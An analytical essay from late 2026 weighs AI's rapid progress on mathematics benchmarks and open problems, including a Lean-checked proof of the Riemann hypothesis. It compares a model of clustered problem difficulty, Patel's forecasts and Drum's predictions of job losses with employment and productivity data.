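The important dates for AI in mathematics fall close together, and they don't depend on how anyone measures ability. In 2021 the best language models failed most of the problems that strong school pupils can solve. In November 2026 a mathematician working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Over the same five years, AI had little visible effect on American productivity or employment.

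### From school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

The series starts with MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school competitions that researchers at Berkeley published in 2021. The best model got 7% of them right. One of the researchers, Jacob Steinhardt, then commissioned forecasts of future scores. The forecasters expected 13% by June 2022 and about 50% in 2025. Google's model Minerva reached 50% in June 2022.

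The International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school pupils, came next. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind read the problems in English, kept to the pupils' time limit and each scored 35, enough for gold.

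FrontierMath is harder still. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest group, Tier 4, includes problems that take days. The table lists the Tier 4 scores and the best-known open problems that AI helped settle.

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 7% on MATH |
| June 2022 | 50% on MATH |
| July 2024 | Olympiad: one point short of gold |
| July 2025 | Olympiad: gold |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro: 13% on FrontierMath Tier 4 |
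| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro: 31% on Tier 4 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro: 38% on Tier 4 |
| May 2026 | An OpenAI model disproves the unit distance conjecture |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 finds a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture |
| By September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: 98% on a revised Tier 4 |
| September 2026 | An OpenAI model solves the Navier–Stokes problem |
| October 2026 | OpenAI publishes results on 372 problems |
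| November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis |

The first three Tier 4 scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the last comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The jump from 38% to 98% overstates the improvement. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026 because of errors, including 19 of the 50 in Tier 4. If no model could have scored on the 19 faulty problems, GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 correct answers in March were about 60% of the possible total. Going from about 60% to 98% in roughly half a year is still fast.

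This progress was also hard to foresee from the models of 2025. For *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times. Each run added fewer new solutions than the last, and the total seemed to be approaching a limit below 50%. Even running every available model repeatedly would probably have left 30% unsolved. The estimate may well have been right about those models, but their successors solved nearly all the hardest problems within about a year.

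The October release was much larger than earlier successes. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that they cover 372 groups of results and that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of the problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error.

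The Riemann hypothesis took far more human work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent months guiding Claude. The proof is a 17-million-line program in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. In English, it would run to more than 250,000 pages. The day after the proof's release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the program and several independently written checkers had accepted it. Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true, but they will need years to understand why.

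### Whether anything rose steadily underneath

The number of open problems AI had solved rose from almost zero to hundreds in under a year. Epoch AI's general index of capability showed no comparable jump. The best score rose by about 20 points in the fourteen months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, released in August 2025. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, a further rise of 16 points in roughly thirteen months.

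GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on a version of the index that uses only mathematics tests. That is four points above its score on the general index, a gap equal to about three months of progress at the recent pace. But one score can't show whether mathematical ability rose steadily, and the distances between scores on the general index depend partly on the curve Epoch AI assumes. At most, we can say that a reasonable measure of overall ability stayed on trend while the number of solved problems rose sharply.

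The count also depends on how hard people try. A company that tries 4,000 problems this year after trying 40 last year will solve many more, even with the same model. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate. Companies also often don't disclose the cost or how much human experts helped.

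Adamczewski and Bloom therefore gave five AI models the same 68 problems, with the same budget of $300 per problem and no human help. They chose the problems for interest and difficulty from 652 unsolved ones posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. Astra's 3% is well below OpenAI's 9%, partly because OpenAI used a different model and partly because these problems were still open in August 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) notes that AI had its greatest mathematical successes on Erdős's problems, so AI had probably already solved many of the easier ones.

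### When difficulties cluster

Steadily rising ability can produce a sudden rush of solutions if many problems are about equally hard. Suppose there are 4,000 open problems, and an AI solves every problem whose difficulty is below its own ability A. If difficulties follow a bell curve centred on 180 index points with standard deviation σ, the number solved is

N = 4,000 × Φ((A − 180)/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. In the table, ability rises by 7.5 points every six months, which is close to the recent pace of Epoch AI's index. In the third column the difficulties are tightly clustered, and in the fourth they are spread four times as widely.

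| Month | Ability | Solved if σ = 6 | Solved if σ = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0 | 423 |
| 6 | 157.5 | 0 | 697 |
| 12 | 165 | 25 | 1,064 |
| 18 | 172.5 | 423 | 1,509 |
| 24 | 180 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 30 | 187.5 | 3,577 | 2,491 |
| 36 | 195 | 3,975 | 2,936 |

If the problems' difficulties are clustered, someone counting solutions sees none for the first six months, a handful after a year, and 17 times as many at month 18, even though ability rises by the same amount in every row. The numbers are invented, but month 18 looks much like OpenAI's October release.

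Open problems are likely to cluster in difficulty, starting at about the limit of human ability, because mathematicians have already solved most of the easier ones. An AI would therefore solve hardly any of them until it passed that limit, and then it could solve many. This argument is strongest for problems that experts have worked on for decades. It is weaker for the Erdős problems that AI solved first, because perhaps nobody had tried some of them.

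In Drum's lake, the water rises faster and faster towards one threshold. Here ability rises at a constant rate, and the suddenness comes from thousands of thresholds lying close together. This explanation therefore needs neither exponential growth nor a scale with a true zero. It also implies that the rush will end, because few problems are left after month 30 and they are the hardest.

The Erdős test is one way to check this. If difficulties cluster as tightly as in the third column, successors to a model that solves 3% of the problems should solve about 26% after six months and 73% after a year. With the wider spread, the figures are only 6% and 10%. Two solved problems give only a rough starting estimate, but the predictions are so far apart that the results of late 2027 should help to choose between them.

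A sudden improvement in methods would also explain what happened in 2026, and the model behind the October results may have been such an improvement. To rule this out, a researcher would need to give every model since 2024 the same open problems and the same budget. If the older models' partial attempts got steadily closer to a proof, that would support the clustering explanation.

### Patel's change of mind

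The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel saw the speed of progress in mathematics as a reason to expect similar progress elsewhere. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thought it would then match the best experts in every field by 2030.

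Patel concedes that AI has been best at mathematics that involves working through well-defined problems with enormous persistence and combining ideas from neighbouring fields, and that it does not invent new theories. This is a serious limitation in mathematics, because mathematicians value new concepts more than learning whether an obscure conjecture is true. He argues that AI companies care more about making training work better than about new concepts, and that they have made fifteen years of progress without much theory. So the skills AI already has should be worth more in AI research than in mathematics.

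His example is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which researchers published in 2017. A friend of Patel's who works in AI believes they could have invented it two years earlier from ideas already in circulation. If that is typical, there may be many more such combinations of existing ideas for a machine that keeps searching to find.

The weak point in Patel's argument is checking whether ideas work. The Lean community needed one day to confirm a proof that nobody understood. A company can test a training method only by training a model with it, so AI could propose thousands of good ideas a week and still have to wait for chips to test them. The argument is therefore strongest for improvements that show up in small experiments that need few chips.

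Machine checking also makes mathematics unusually well suited to reinforcement learning, but no such check can tell whether a research question is good. In an interview with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson, Patel discussed how it can take a century to find out whether a new concept was valuable. Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel answers that AI solved Navier–Stokes, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize, without being able to do either.

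An AI also has to prove a theorem only once, because a theorem stays proven (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). OpenAI could publish its successes on 9% of problems and ignore the other 91%, whereas a bookkeeper has to balance the accounts reliably.

Even in mathematics, more results may not mean more progress. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) describes an explosion of output and imagines a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics but the subject still stalls. Litt presents this as a possibility to avoid, not a prediction.

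### Drum's forecast of job losses

Drum's 2013 article was mainly about work. He expected robots to take over more and more jobs, and the income from that work to go to the robots' owners. In the early stages, he expected a smaller share of people to have jobs, companies to pile up cash and invest less, and workers to get a smaller share of national income. In 2017 he told readers that a robot would take their job within forty years, whatever the job was.

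| Drum's forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A smaller share of people have jobs | Wrong so far |
| Companies invest less | Wrong |
| Workers' share of income falls | Right, but the fall began long before modern AI |
| Losses come slowly enough for people to deny them | Impossible to score yet |
| Robots can take any job by 2057 | Open |

About 76% of Americans aged 25 to 54 had jobs in 2013, and more than 80% did in 2025. Companies are investing in AI on a scale that does not fit Drum's second sign. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, puts the 2025 commitments of six large technology companies at roughly $300 billion. Drum's third sign has held up best. International Business Times reported in December that pay and benefits came to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, which put 2026 on course to be the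 first year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

The best evidence that AI has already reduced employment concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used payroll records covering millions of Americans. They compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, with workers of the same age in less exposed occupations. Since late 2022, employment in the exposed group had fallen by 13% relative to the less exposed group. There was no such fall among older workers in the same exposed occupations.

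The timing is a problem for this result because the decline began when AI could do very little of a programmer's job, and just as higher interest rates ended a hiring boom in the technology industry. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing workers within the same company, which helps but can't remove every difference between junior programmers and other junior staff.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI with official records of their pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time, but their earnings and hours barely changed, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1%. In October 2025, Yale's Budget Lab likewise found no discernible disruption across the US labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's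 release.

All three studies predate the AI agents of 2026, which can work alone for hours or days. More recent figures are hard to interpret. In the February speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr (2026), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that job creation had been near zero over the previous year. The labour force had hardly grown either, and unemployment was close to the level economists expect in the long run, so the lack of new jobs may not be the start of Drum's forecast, though it resembles it.

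### Output and productivity

AI has clearly raised American output, though mostly through spending on it in the hope of later profits. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November 2026, that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small relative to the boom because most of the money goes on imports. Rising share prices also add to GDP by making shareholders feel richer and spend more, an effect that Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, describes too. Furman estimates that the two effects, neither of which depends on AI doing any useful work, add up to about 0.6%.

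If AI were doing much of the work, output per hour should rise faster. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that it was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), from ITIF, a technology-policy institute in Washington, gives averages of 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6% since. Productivity is growing half a percentage point faster than its average since 2007, but slightly more slowly than in the decades before, when today's chatbots didn't exist. Furman calls the signs of a gain from AI "debatable and not large".

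Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. He thinks productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that the economy is entering a "harvest phase" (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The later figures don't yet support this. A take-off should bring faster growth each year, but growth of 2.1% was at the low end of the previous two years' range.

### Why the work is slow to change

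One explanation is that AI isn't reliable enough, which would fit the failures Hong found on Epoch AI's own work. Patel has argued for a year and a half that models also lack basic abilities to learn on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls it totally wrong to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He still forecasts superintelligence by 2030 because he expects AI researchers, helped by AI, to supply the missing abilities.

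Another explanation is that businesses take time to reorganise. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) made a comparison with electric motors. Factories had been built around one large engine that drove every machine through belts. Electricity allowed a better layout, but only if owners were willing to redesign the building. Most of the gain came after the First World War had begun, more than thirty years after the first power stations. Liberty Street Economics describes a related effect called the productivity J-curve. While companies retrain staff and rebuild their systems, the costs appear in the statistics at once and the benefits appear later, so measured productivity can fall before it rises.

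The tasks AI can't do may also protect the jobs that include them. If AI takes over 60% of a lawyer's work and the lawyer spends the freed time on the other 40%, the lawyer can handle two and a half times as many cases. If lower prices bring in two and a half times as many clients, law firms still need just as many lawyers. Employment falls only if demand grows by less, or when AI can do the remaining tasks.

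Drum's defenders can reply that the lake argument predicts a quiet economy. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* offers some support. Its Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video animation, to a standard that human judges think a client would accept. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the index came out in 2025. Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8%, which is almost three doublings, and another increase by the same factor would bring the share close to 100%. But the share can't keep doubling as it nears 100%. The recent pace also depends heavily on one result, since the next-best model completed only 8.3%.

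The reply was also more convincing in 2013, when computers could do little that looked like thought. By late 2026, AI was solving problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. A defender of the lake argument now has to say that the threshold for the economy is much higher than the one for mathematics, which means giving up Drum's analogy of a single lake.

These explanations predict different things over the next few years.

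| If the main cause is | we should see |
|---|---|
| poor reliability | gains first where mistakes are cheap to find and fix |
| slow reorganisation | new companies built around AI far outproducing old ones that use the same models |
| tasks that remain human | output per worker rising in exposed jobs well before employment falls |
| a threshold not yet reached | new and old companies alike gaining little until a better model appears |

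The most useful comparison is between new and old companies, because a new company has no habits or machinery to replace. If small firms founded in 2026 produce several times as much per worker as established competitors, AI is already good enough and reorganisation is the obstacle. If they produce no more, AI is not yet good enough. A pause in AI progress would be just as informative, because reorganisation would keep raising productivity for years with the same models, as it did with electric motors, while under the lake argument the gains would stop.

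National statistics could eventually show whether AI's contribution is doubling. A generous assumption is that AI accounts for the whole extra half point of productivity growth in 2026, by taking over 0.5% of all work at negligible cost. If its share of work then doubles every year, it will add about half a point to growth in 2027, one point in 2028, two in 2029 and more than four in 2030. American productivity has never grown that fast for long, so the change would be obvious. If AI is still adding half a point in 2030, its share of work will have grown by roughly equal steps, and the lake analogy will have been wrong about how AI enters the economy.
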